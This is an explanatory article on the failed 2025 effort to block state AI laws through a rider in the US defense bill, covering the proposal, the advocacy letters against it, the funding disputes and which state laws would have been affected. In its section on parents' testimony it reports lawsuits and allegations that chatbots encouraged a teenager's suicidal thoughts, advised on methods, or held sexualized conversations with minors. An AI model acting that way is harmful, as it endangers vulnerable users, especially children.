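# Advocacy groups against the AI preemption rider in the 2025 US defense bill

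## The proposal to block state AI laws through the defense bill

In November and December 2025, Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives, working with the White House, tried to block state laws on artificial intelligence by adding a clause to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Child-safety, AI-safety, consumer and civil-liberties groups campaigned against the clause. Negotiators left it out of the final bill, and President Donald Trump then signed an executive order aimed at many of the same state laws. Nobody ever published the text of the clause that supporters and opponents were debating.

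### The defense bill and the meaning of preemption

The NDAA sets defense policy and authorizes military spending, but separate appropriations acts supply the money. Several of the letters against the clause nonetheless call the NDAA a spending bill, as do the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* and Lima-Strong's press article *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill's structure, the previous year's act ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion but provided no budget authority.

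Congress had enacted a defense authorization for 64 fiscal years in a row. Because legislators expect the bill to pass, they use it to carry riders, which are provisions on other subjects. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has gone through the defense bill.

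The last stage of the process also favors late additions. Each chamber passes its own version of the bill, and negotiators, mainly from the two Armed Services committees, traditionally merge them into a conference report. Members can debate that report but cannot amend it, according to a second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), which covers procedure. Most members can therefore accept or reject a rider added at this stage only by voting on the whole bill.

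The House passed its version of the defense bill in September 2025, and the Senate passed its own in October. Neither version contained a clause on state AI laws, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the rider.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It can set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wanted a floor. She told Semafor that there should be a national base standard but that states should be free to go further. A moratorium is an unusual ceiling because it stops the states without necessarily putting any federal rule in place of theirs. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected to this. He said he could understand a federal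 standard that preempted the states, but that the proposal amounted to telling them to do nothing until Congress worked out what it wanted.

### The defeat of the spring moratorium

Congress had already rejected one such measure that year. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. Senate rules limit such bills to spending and revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, championed a version that denied states that regulated AI heavily access to $500 million in new broadband grants. Democrats maintained that the wording also put part of the program's existing $42.45 billion at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a five-year compromise and then turned against it. She said the provision could let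 large technology companies continue to exploit children, among others, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank opposed to preemption. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, a margin that overstates the opposition because Cruz himself voted with the majority.

The budget rule did not apply to the defense bill, so supporters of preemption no longer had to tie it to broadband money. But the NDAA would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, whereas a budget bill can pass with a simple majority. Lima-Strong concluded at the outset that the sponsors would have to write something narrower than the original ban.

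### From Scalise's remark to the executive order

The second attempt became public on 17 November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, that leaders were "looking at" putting the language into the NDAA. That evening, Schatz called the idea "a poison pill" and promised that Democrats would block it.

Trump endorsed the plan on his Truth Social network the next day. Press reports quote different wordings. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, quotes the instruction "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," while the wording in Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) includes a promise to protect children and prevent censorship. Duball, in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, wrote that Trump had made no direct public statement during the July fight,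 and thought the endorsement might lead some Republicans who had opposed the earlier effort to support this one. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had come out against the effort earlier that day, did not change his position.

On 19 November, more than 250 organizations sent congressional leaders a letter against the rider. The same day, news outlets obtained a draft executive order, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, printed in full. The draft would have set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration judged onerous. A White House official described talk of possible orders as speculation.

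By Thursday, 20 November, sources were telling Axios that the order would probably be delayed, and House leaders pressed ahead with legislation. "The president is pressing forward," Cruz told reporters that day, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. Members of the committees in charge of the defense bill were less enthusiastic. Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he had not been focusing on it. Representative Rob Wittman of Virginia, who sits on the House Armed Services Committee, expected the clause to be left out. He accepted the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules but did not want to displace those rules without a considered federal framework to replace them. Two Democratic senators from Massachusetts, Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren, urged their colleagues to oppose the whole defense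 bill if it contained a moratorium.

The talks ran through the Thanksgiving recess. Everett (2025) reported on 1 December in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that House leaders wanted the clause at Trump's request, but that congressional leaders would not let it stop the defense bill from passing. If the clause was dropped, Trump might act by executive order. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said the same day that the proposal had not yet reached the leadership level.

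On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the clause and said leaders were looking at other places. He explained that the NDAA is a bill on which "you have to build a separate coalition," according to PYMNTS, citing The Hill. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reports that Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, had heard that the idea had lost momentum and lacked support.

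StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* confirmed that the NDAA text, released a few days late on Sunday, 7 December, did not include the clause. Trump announced a "ONE RULE" executive order the following morning and signed it on 11 December. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), kept the task force and the threat to broadband money, and told two presidential advisers to draft preemption legislation for Congress. Unlike the rider, the order could not itself preempt state AI laws. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group opposed to the moratorium, said there was no real dispute that Congress has that power and the president does not. The search for a bill to carry preemption continued into 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in June that Blackburn was negotiating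 with the White House to pair preemption of some state AI laws with online safety measures for children.

### Reports of what the clause would have contained

Accounts of the rider's contents come from journalists, most of them citing unnamed people close to the talks, and describe more than one proposal. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) reported on 20 November that various drafts were circulating and still changing, from language that mirrored California's new AI law to a "limited preemption" model. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) cited sources who spoke of overriding "some state laws," with New York and California as the targets. Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described other versions that would have let AI companies avoid state regulation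 if they agreed to federal standards in areas such as child safety.

In late November a source told TechCrunch that negotiators were trying to narrow the clause and might let states keep their authority over transparency and children's safety. BusinessGhana reposted the article as *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on 2 December that the White House was seeking something that "preserves states' rights."

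These versions would have had different effects. California's new law requires large developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish safety frameworks and file summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A federal copy of that law could have applied the same duties nationwide while barring states from adding to them. A clause that spared state transparency laws might have preserved California's law and removed others. A plain moratorium could have suspended them all. Two days after Scalise's retreat, Broadband Breakfast still could not establish what the text would have been, and MacKenzie had noted earlier that neither its duration nor its scope was known. Any claim that the rider would have struck down a particular law therefore assumes which draft would have survived.

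### The supporters' case for one national rule

Supporters' first argument was that complying with many different state rules is costly. In its fact sheet on the December order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and argued that lower compliance costs would make it easier to enter the industry. The US Chamber of Commerce also backed a moratorium. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. S&P Global (2025) reported that the group attributed the savings to cheaper procurement and to extra tax revenue from an AI-driven rise in productivity. The estimate therefore depends partly on a forecast of how much faster the economy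 would grow without state rules.

The count of 1,000 bills can also mislead, because companies have to comply only with bills that become law. TechCrunch reported that 38 states passed just over 100 laws that year, and cited a study that found 69 percent of them imposed no requirements on AI developers. The patchwork is therefore smaller than the fact sheet suggests, though a few demanding laws in large states could still be costly.

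Supporters said the burden would fall hardest on startups. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and led the push for the rider, described "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025). In January 2026 a coalition of free-market groups and trade associations argued in a letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), that large firms may be able to absorb the legal costs of inconsistent rules but new entrants cannot, and that consumers end up with higher prices and fewer choices. This argument fits some state laws better than others. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination covers both the developers of "high-risk" systems and the businesses that use them, so it could well apply to small companies.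 The California safety law and a similar New York bill applied to large developers. The companies that pressed for preemption included Meta, OpenAI and Google, alongside the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, according to another Insurance Journal (2025) report.

Supporters treated the proposal as urgent because of competition with China. Trump warned that without a single standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race." According to Fox News, Cruz had long wanted to free the industry from regulation so that the United States could keep an edge over foreign adversaries. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that streamlined regulation gave Beijing an advantage. None of these statements includes an estimate of how much state laws slow American developers. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders replied that AI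 companies already comply with tougher rules in the European Union and that most industries manage under varying state laws.

Supporters also argued that AI is inherently a national matter. In an 8 December post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative outlet, Sacks wrote that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. He called this "clearly interstate commerce," which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Opponents disputed whether Congress should use this power before agreeing on a federal standard, but few denied that it has the power.

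A related complaint was that the largest states had too much influence over AI policy nationwide. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had told a House hearing in September that the ideal of states as laboratories fails when one or two of them effectively set the rules for everyone (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads*). Scalise warned that states like California could "wreck the ability to innovate" and compared them with Europe (Werner, 2025, in *Scalise Says GOP Searching for New Path to Advance AI Preemption*). Some conservatives wanted their own states to protect them from biased AI, but Sacks argued that state laws against it would achieve little while California had the most market power.

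Supporters disagreed about what should replace the state laws. Sacks denied that he was proposing a moratorium and said states would keep their powers over child safety and local AI infrastructure. The January coalition asked for a temporary pause while Congress wrote a national framework. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of an industry-funded political committee. He told TechCrunch that preemption could go ahead without new AI-specific federal consumer protections because existing law on fraud and product liability was enough.

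## The letters and the parents' testimony

Opponents of the rider put their case to Congress mainly through open letters. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized the 19 November letter from more than 250 organizations to the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two Armed Services committees. State officials, clergy and whistleblower groups sent their own letters over the next two weeks, and parents whose children had died protested near the Capitol.

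### The November letter

Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) responds to the claim that state rules hold back innovation. It argues that people trust and adopt a new technology more readily when companies answer for the harm they cause. The signers cited the industrial revolution and the automobile but gave no evidence from AI itself. The automobile is also an awkward precedent for state authority, because since 1966 federal law has set safety standards for new cars and generally barred states from setting different ones.

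The signers then argued that Congress had failed to pass comprehensive protections and that states had stepped in. They wrote that two-thirds of states, including Kentucky, Ohio, North Dakota and New Jersey, had considered laws to fill the gap. Like the White House's count of bills, this figure does not distinguish proposed laws from enacted ones.

They also wrote that the rider would bar enforcement actions that attorneys general in at least seven states had shown interest in pursuing. The examples they cited varied in how close they came to enforcement. Texas had opened investigations into the chatbot company Character.AI and other platforms. California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon had issued guidance or advisories. Alabama's attorney general had asked Congress to ban the Chinese AI system DeepSeek from government devices, and Pennsylvania's had asked federal authorities to restrict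 AI in marketing calls.

As evidence of harm, the signers cited press reports of chatbots that held sexualized conversations with minors or encouraged them to hurt themselves and others. They also cited deepfakes (fake images or videos made with AI) that had victimized thousands of women and girls, and biased decisions in health care.

The objection to using the defense bill takes up little of the letter. The signers called the rider a sneaky attempt to revive an idea that the Senate had already rejected. Public Citizen, a consumer group that also signed, argued more fully in its own statement that the defense bill had nothing to do with technology regulation. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced preemption as a separate bill, which met this objection, but more than 130 groups opposed it too, according to Demand Progress' *130+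 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). These groups evidently cared more about what preemption would do to state law than about which bill carried it.

The signers of the November letter came from many fields:

| Field | Some of the signers |
|---|---|
| Child safety | Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
| AI safety | Encode AI, The Alliance for Secure AI |
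| Civil liberties and civil rights | Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Access Now |
| Consumers | Public Citizen, Consumer Federation of America, National Consumers League |
| Unions | Service Employees International Union, Communications Workers of America, SAG-AFTRA, National Nurses United |
| Environment | Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, League of Conservation Voters |
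| Arts and education | OPERA America, Dance/USA, AASA (the school superintendents' association) |

Groups that work mainly on AI safety were a small minority of the signatories. The list also includes a branding company, a German software firm and residents fighting a data center in Minnesota, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many people they represent. Few conservative groups signed, although several opposed the rider through other letters.

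### Letters from state officials, clergy and whistleblowers

Two prominent opponents are not among the signers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote to Congress separately. It said its concerns would be the same whether preemption came in the NDAA, a standalone bill or an executive order, and asked legislators not to override stronger state laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which former Representative Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023, ran its own campaign against the rider. It had worked with many of the November signers in the spring, when Common Sense Media, Encode AI, Young People's Alliance and ARI were the first signers listed on a joint letter against the moratorium. MacKenzie credits ARI with helping to organize more than 130 groups and 260 state legislators against the moratorium and to gather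 over 25,000 petitions from voters. ARI's campaign against the rider included an online tracker of prominent opponents and publicity for letters from people whom Republican leaders might find harder to dismiss than advocacy groups.

One of the letters came from state lawmakers on 24 November. MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, counts over 290 signatories, though the party figures in the same release add up to 280: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states. On either count, more than a third were Republicans. The lawmakers wrote that they regularly heard from constituents about online harms and needed to keep the power to respond.

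The faith leaders' letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) hosted, has the same date. It has 43 signature lines, three of them shared by two people. The signers included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, more than a dozen rabbis and Mat Staver, founder of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel. They argued that the people closest to a community can often judge its needs best, and that a moratorium would shut congregations and local lawmakers out of decisions about schools, courts and hospitals. They supported a strong federal framework if it strengthened the states' role rather than replacing it.

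The next day, 36 attorneys general, led by those of New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah, sent a letter. According to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), they warned of AI-enabled scams, "delusional" chatbot outputs that endanger mental health, and inappropriate conversations with children. NAAG (2025), the attorneys general's national association, lists Louisiana, the home state of both Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson, among the signatories. Texas and Florida are not on the list.

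The whistleblower groups' letter of 2 December, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), warned that preemption would weaken whistleblower protections, a problem the others had not raised. Its signatories, ten organizations and seven individuals including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, explained that many state laws protect employees who report a violation of law. If Congress removes a state's AI rules, employees who would have reported breaches of those rules no longer have a violation to report and so lose their protection, even though the whistleblower law survives. The signatories added that California's new safety law goes further because it covers warnings of catastrophic risk even where nobody has broken a law.

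The groups supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill, but refused in advance to accept it in exchange for preemption. They reasoned that a federal right to report violations would be much less useful if states could no longer make the rules that companies might violate.

### The parents' protest and the evidence from individual cases

On the evening of Monday, 1 December, bereaved parents and their supporters projected slogans onto the National Gallery of Art, a few blocks from the Capitol. The slogans included "Stop Sacks' AI Preemption" and "AI Amnesty Harms Kids," according to BriefGlance's *Parents vs. Preemption* (2025). Photo captions from Heat Initiative (2025), a child-safety group, name six parents who took part: Lori Schott, Maurine Molak, Deb Schmill, Joann Bogard, Christine McComas and Sam Chapman. Heat Initiative organized the protest with ParentsTogether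 Action, Young People's Alliance and the families.

At least two of the deaths involved social media rather than chatbots. Schott's daughter died by suicide after a depression that Schott blames on TikTok, and Heat Initiative attributes the death of McComas's daughter Grace, who was 15, to social media harms. Schott connected the issue to AI by pointing to the algorithms that choose what children see. Whether the rider would have affected laws on such algorithms depended on how its unpublished text defined AI.

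Four days later, child-safety organizations asked Trump not to sign the executive order. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group on marriage and the family, published their letter in *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). The institute describes the signers as several dozen organizations, but the published list has 22. Seven of them had signed the November letter, including Common Sense Media, Fairplay and Encode AI. Others, such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, had not. The signers granted that a patchwork of laws could inhibit innovation, but they objected to removing the protections that states had already passed while families waited for Congress. They asked for a federal child-safety standard that would leave states free to deal with future threats.

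In its introduction to the letter, the Institute for Family Studies describes a case from *60 Minutes*. A teenager told a Character.AI chatbot 55 times that she was suicidal, and her parents say it never directed her to help. The whistleblower groups cited Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods.

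The evidence for these harms varies in strength. Leaked company documents showed that Meta's guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, while the Raine and Character.AI cases rest largely on what the parents allege. The whistleblower groups also suggested that legal protection for employees might have saved Raine's life, but this is conjecture. It assumes that an employee knew of the danger and would have reported it in time.

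Even a fully proven case shows only that the harm occurs. To learn whether a state law prevents it, researchers would have to compare similar harms before and after the law, or in states with and without one. None of these letters cites such a comparison, and some of the best-known laws, including Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, had not yet taken effect. The cases still give a reason to want some rule, state or federal, which is why both sides of the preemption debate promised to protect children.

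### The proposed trade for child-safety bills

In late November the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced a hearing on 19 child-safety bills, including a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies suspected that the bills were meant to get child-safety advocates to stop opposing preemption. In *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* (2025), they cited a Politico Pro report that Capitol Hill insiders widely saw the bills that way.

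Blackburn had helped defeat the spring moratorium. *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, quotes her as saying that Congress should first pass legislation such as KOSA. A bargain that paired such legislation with preemption could in principle have met her condition and given supporters of preemption the votes they lacked.

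Toscano and Hayden argued that negotiators were writing the defense bill in private, where lobbyists could weaken the child-safety measures while also securing preemption. The House had already removed KOSA's "duty of care," which would have required social media companies to design their platforms with children's wellbeing in mind. Blackburn herself criticized the House version for this. A companion privacy bill still let children aged 13 and over consent to the collection of their data without their parents' approval. Toscano and Hayden concluded that children would gain little if states gave up their authority over AI in return for these bills.

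They wanted Congress to take preemption out of the NDAA and pass child-safety bills on their own. They wrote that a narrow form of preemption might be appropriate in a separate bill on a federal AI standard. Carson takes a similar position in an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, saying that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach." Both positions allow for a deal, but only if the federal rules are strong enough to replace what the states would lose.

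The White House tried the trade again in its 2026 talks with Blackburn, over a package that included KOSA and measures against deepfakes, according to Axios. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that by late June the proposal was meeting resistance from lawmakers, advocates and some administration officials. On 29 June the House passed a children's package by 267 to 117, again without the duty of care. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported the vote and said key senators gave the package little chance in that form. The dispute over the terms that Toscano and Hayden had described was still unresolved seven months later.

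### Did the groups defeat the rider?

After Scalise's retreat, ARI claimed a victory for the opposition. MacKenzie's release, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, quotes Carson as saying that the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back" and that Congress had got the message. But the rider never came to a vote, so no roll call shows which members the campaign persuaded.

The evidence that the groups had influence is somewhat better for the spring. Toscano and Hayden credit child-safety advocates with much of the 99-to-1 result. Blackburn said she reversed her position to protect "kids, creators and conservatives," and the coalition's letter had warned that the moratorium would strip protections from children and creators. But IAPP treats these as her own legislative priorities, so the groups may have reinforced a view she already held.

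The moratorium faced an obstacle in the Senate in any case, because Republicans held 53 seats and needed at least seven votes from the other side to reach 60. Markey and Warren (2025) told fellow Democrats that they had "direct control" over whether it became law. Punchbowl's first report on the plan, reprinted in The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025), called it "a really big lift" before any of the autumn letters had gone out. The plan would need support from some of the same members who had removed the spring version, and leaders dislike additions that lose the defense bill votes. The report also found that moderate Democrats were interested in a federal law that preempted the states, though not in a blanket pause without a federal standard, so Democrats were not certain to oppose every possible draft.

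Republicans were divided as well. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri conceded to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, that some state rules were probably bad ideas, but he wanted to keep state protections for children against pornography and exploitation. Broadband Breakfast lists several Republican lawmakers and governors among the fierce opponents, along with reluctant members of the defense committees. These officials had their own reasons, such as states' rights or the fate of the defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* puts much of the blame on the sponsors, arguing that by opening with preemption and no meaningful federal standard, they united opponents who agreed on little else.

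The rider probably lacked the votes from the start, and the groups made them harder to win. Some of their efforts came too late to matter much. The parents protested the evening before Scalise conceded, and the whistleblower letter is dated the day he conceded. The child-safety groups also failed to stop Trump's executive order, which didn't need a vote in Congress.

### Money and the charge of regulatory capture

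Sacks offered money as another explanation for the opposition to preemption. In October 2025, a month before the rider became public, he accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it was using fear to shape the rules to its own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

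In November Sacks widened the charge to donors in effective altruism, arguing that they had manufactured public distrust of AI. The movement tries to use evidence to do the most good and has heavily funded work on AI risk. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the claim to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a few of these donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognize. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns.

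The charge is accurate about part of ARI's funding. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, among its supporters, along with the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals. ARI says it takes no money from for-profit corporations. Encode AI has received grants linked to the Omidyar philanthropies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).

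This funding helps explain how ARI could run a national campaign. It does not explain why 36 attorneys general, the large unions or the parents opposed the rider, and it has no bearing on whether their claims about state law were correct. Anthropic did not sign the November letter, but Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the company gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, an AI-safety advocacy group that Carson helps lead. Although the gift came after the rider had failed, it ties Anthropic financially to one of the rider's leading opponents.

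The AI industry was also spending money to promote preemption while Congress considered the rider. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had started with more than $100 million. On 24 November it launched a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, with advertisements and a plan for 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing uniform national policy* (2025). Its advocacy arm, Leamer's Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted.

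Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors either. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies had passed at least $5.5 million to political committees while keeping its own donors anonymous. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future still had roughly $31 million in July 2026 and that groups focused on AI safety and transparency had raised far less than the industry.

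## Which state laws the groups said would fall

Demand Progress and the other groups had not seen the clause when they signed the November letter, but they wrote that protections for civil rights and children's privacy "would be invalidated," along with transparency rules for consumer-facing chatbots and other safeguards, "even those that are uncontroversial." They added that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and still be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public." They did not name any specific state law that would be invalidated.

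### Wording carried over from the spring

Most of the letter repeats Demand Progress's letter of 19 May 2025 against the spring moratorium. The comparison with the automobile, the list of harms, and the references to two-thirds of states and seven attorneys general appear nearly word for word in both.

In May the signers cited Section 43201(c) of the House budget bill, called it a "total immunity provision" and said it would block enforcement of all state and local AI legislation for a decade. In November they dropped the section number and the word "immunity". They still said companies would be unaccountable, but now included those that use harmful technology as well as those that make it. They also kept a sentence saying that "this preemption language" would bar action by the attorneys general, although no text of the defense bill rider had been published by then.

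The spring text was a reasonable guide to the rider, since House leaders were openly reviving the same idea, but a weaker one than the letter implies. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a Center for American Progress analysis published the same day as the letter, attributed the moratorium's failure partly to awkward workarounds meant to satisfy the Senate's budget rules, which did not apply to the defense bill. Some drafts that journalists described also exempted child-safety or transparency laws, which the letter listed among those that would fall.

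### What the spring moratorium covered

The House version, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems could include an ordinary credit-scoring formula, because the term covered any computational process derived from AI, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision.

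The text made an exception for state laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI. States could also enforce requirements under generally applicable laws, which do not single out AI, if those requirements treated AI the same way as other systems with "comparable functions." The text also allowed reasonable fees and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. IAPP reported that the House added the criminal exception shortly before its vote on 22 May, so the May letter addressed an earlier version without it, while the November letter came six months after the change.

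The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws but not from passing them. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said states were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

### ARI's ratings of 16 laws

ARI made the most systematic attempt to identify which laws the moratorium would affect. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) compared the requirements of 16 enacted state laws, selected from five policy areas, with the wording of the House and Senate proposals. He rated six "likely" to be voided, eight "possible" and two "unlikely."

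The six laws in the top category all impose duties specifically on AI. They are Colorado's AI Act, Utah's law requiring some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI, two Illinois laws on AI in hiring, and two California laws on labeling AI-generated content and disclosing training data. The Utah rating supports the November letter's claim about chatbot transparency. The rating of one Illinois law partly supports the letter's claim about civil rights. That law amends the state's Human Rights Act to forbid discriminatory uses of AI by employers. Haykel thought the moratorium would void the amendment, but he did not suggest that it would void the rest of the act.

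Haykel's ratings give less support to the claim about children. He rated all three of the children's laws he examined "possible." New York restricts addictive feeds, Connecticut limits the use of minors' data, and Utah bans features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for minors. Haykel noted that these social media laws did not appear to be the moratorium's intended target, but that its definitions were broad enough to cover recommendation algorithms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's announcement, *Broad Range of AI Laws Preempted Under Federal AI Law Ban*, put children's online safety first in a list of areas at "medium-to-high risk," a stronger description than Haykel's ratings for those three laws.

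Several of the other "possible" ratings depended on legal questions that no court had answered. Tennessee's ELVIS Act extends an existing property right in a person's name and likeness to cover AI imitations of their voice. A court that considered only the amendment would see a law about AI, but one that considered the whole statute might see a general law with a loophole closed. Wisconsin requires political advertisements to disclose synthetic media, and a court might decide that this regulates the output of AI systems rather than the systems themselves.

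Haykel and Cantwell both opposed the moratorium but disagreed about whether it would block New Hampshire's rules for its own agencies. Haykel rated those rules and California's as unlikely to fall. *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) attributes this to the words "entered into interstate commerce," which House negotiators had added. Cantwell listed the New Hampshire law among those the moratorium would preempt, because state agencies buy AI systems on the commercial market.

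Haykel chose his cases to illustrate the moratorium's breadth, so six out of 16 is not an estimate of the share of all state AI laws at risk. The report also predates California's laws on companion chatbots and frontier models, which became central to the debate in the autumn. Haykel is more candid than the letters about the case for preemption, acknowledging that a single national rule could in principle spare startups high compliance costs.

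Alvarez also cited Minnesota and Texas, which ban political deepfakes shortly before an election, and one Texas district court, which requires lawyers to certify that they have not used AI to fabricate evidence or citations. She said the spring text arguably covered such rules and so intruded on powers the Constitution leaves to the states. The House version would probably have spared the two deepfake bans because they carry criminal penalties, but the Senate version had no criminal exception.

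### Would companies have been immune?

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the May letter's references to immunity. He argued that the moratorium gave no company immunity because it spared generally applicable law. Frazier and Thierer (2025) made the same argument at more length in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. They listed the state laws that would still apply to AI, including consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law, and noted that Massachusetts' attorney general had already said such laws cover AI systems.

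An analyst who was not campaigning on either side read the ban the same way. In *Policy analysis*, written for IAPP when the committee text appeared, Zweifel-Keegan concluded that the ban seemed designed to leave technology-neutral law alone and block laws like Colorado's that single out AI. On this reading, the letter's charge is wrong as written, because a company that deliberately built a harmful algorithm could still face a state lawsuit for fraud, negligence or discrimination.

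In *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (2025), the civil rights lawyer David Brody argued that the exception for general law did not work. His first reason was that the House text joined its three non-criminal exceptions with "and," which taken literally meant that a law had to satisfy all three. Contract law would fail the first condition because its main purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. Brody concluded that the moratorium would block all state civil law wherever someone made meaningful use of a computer.

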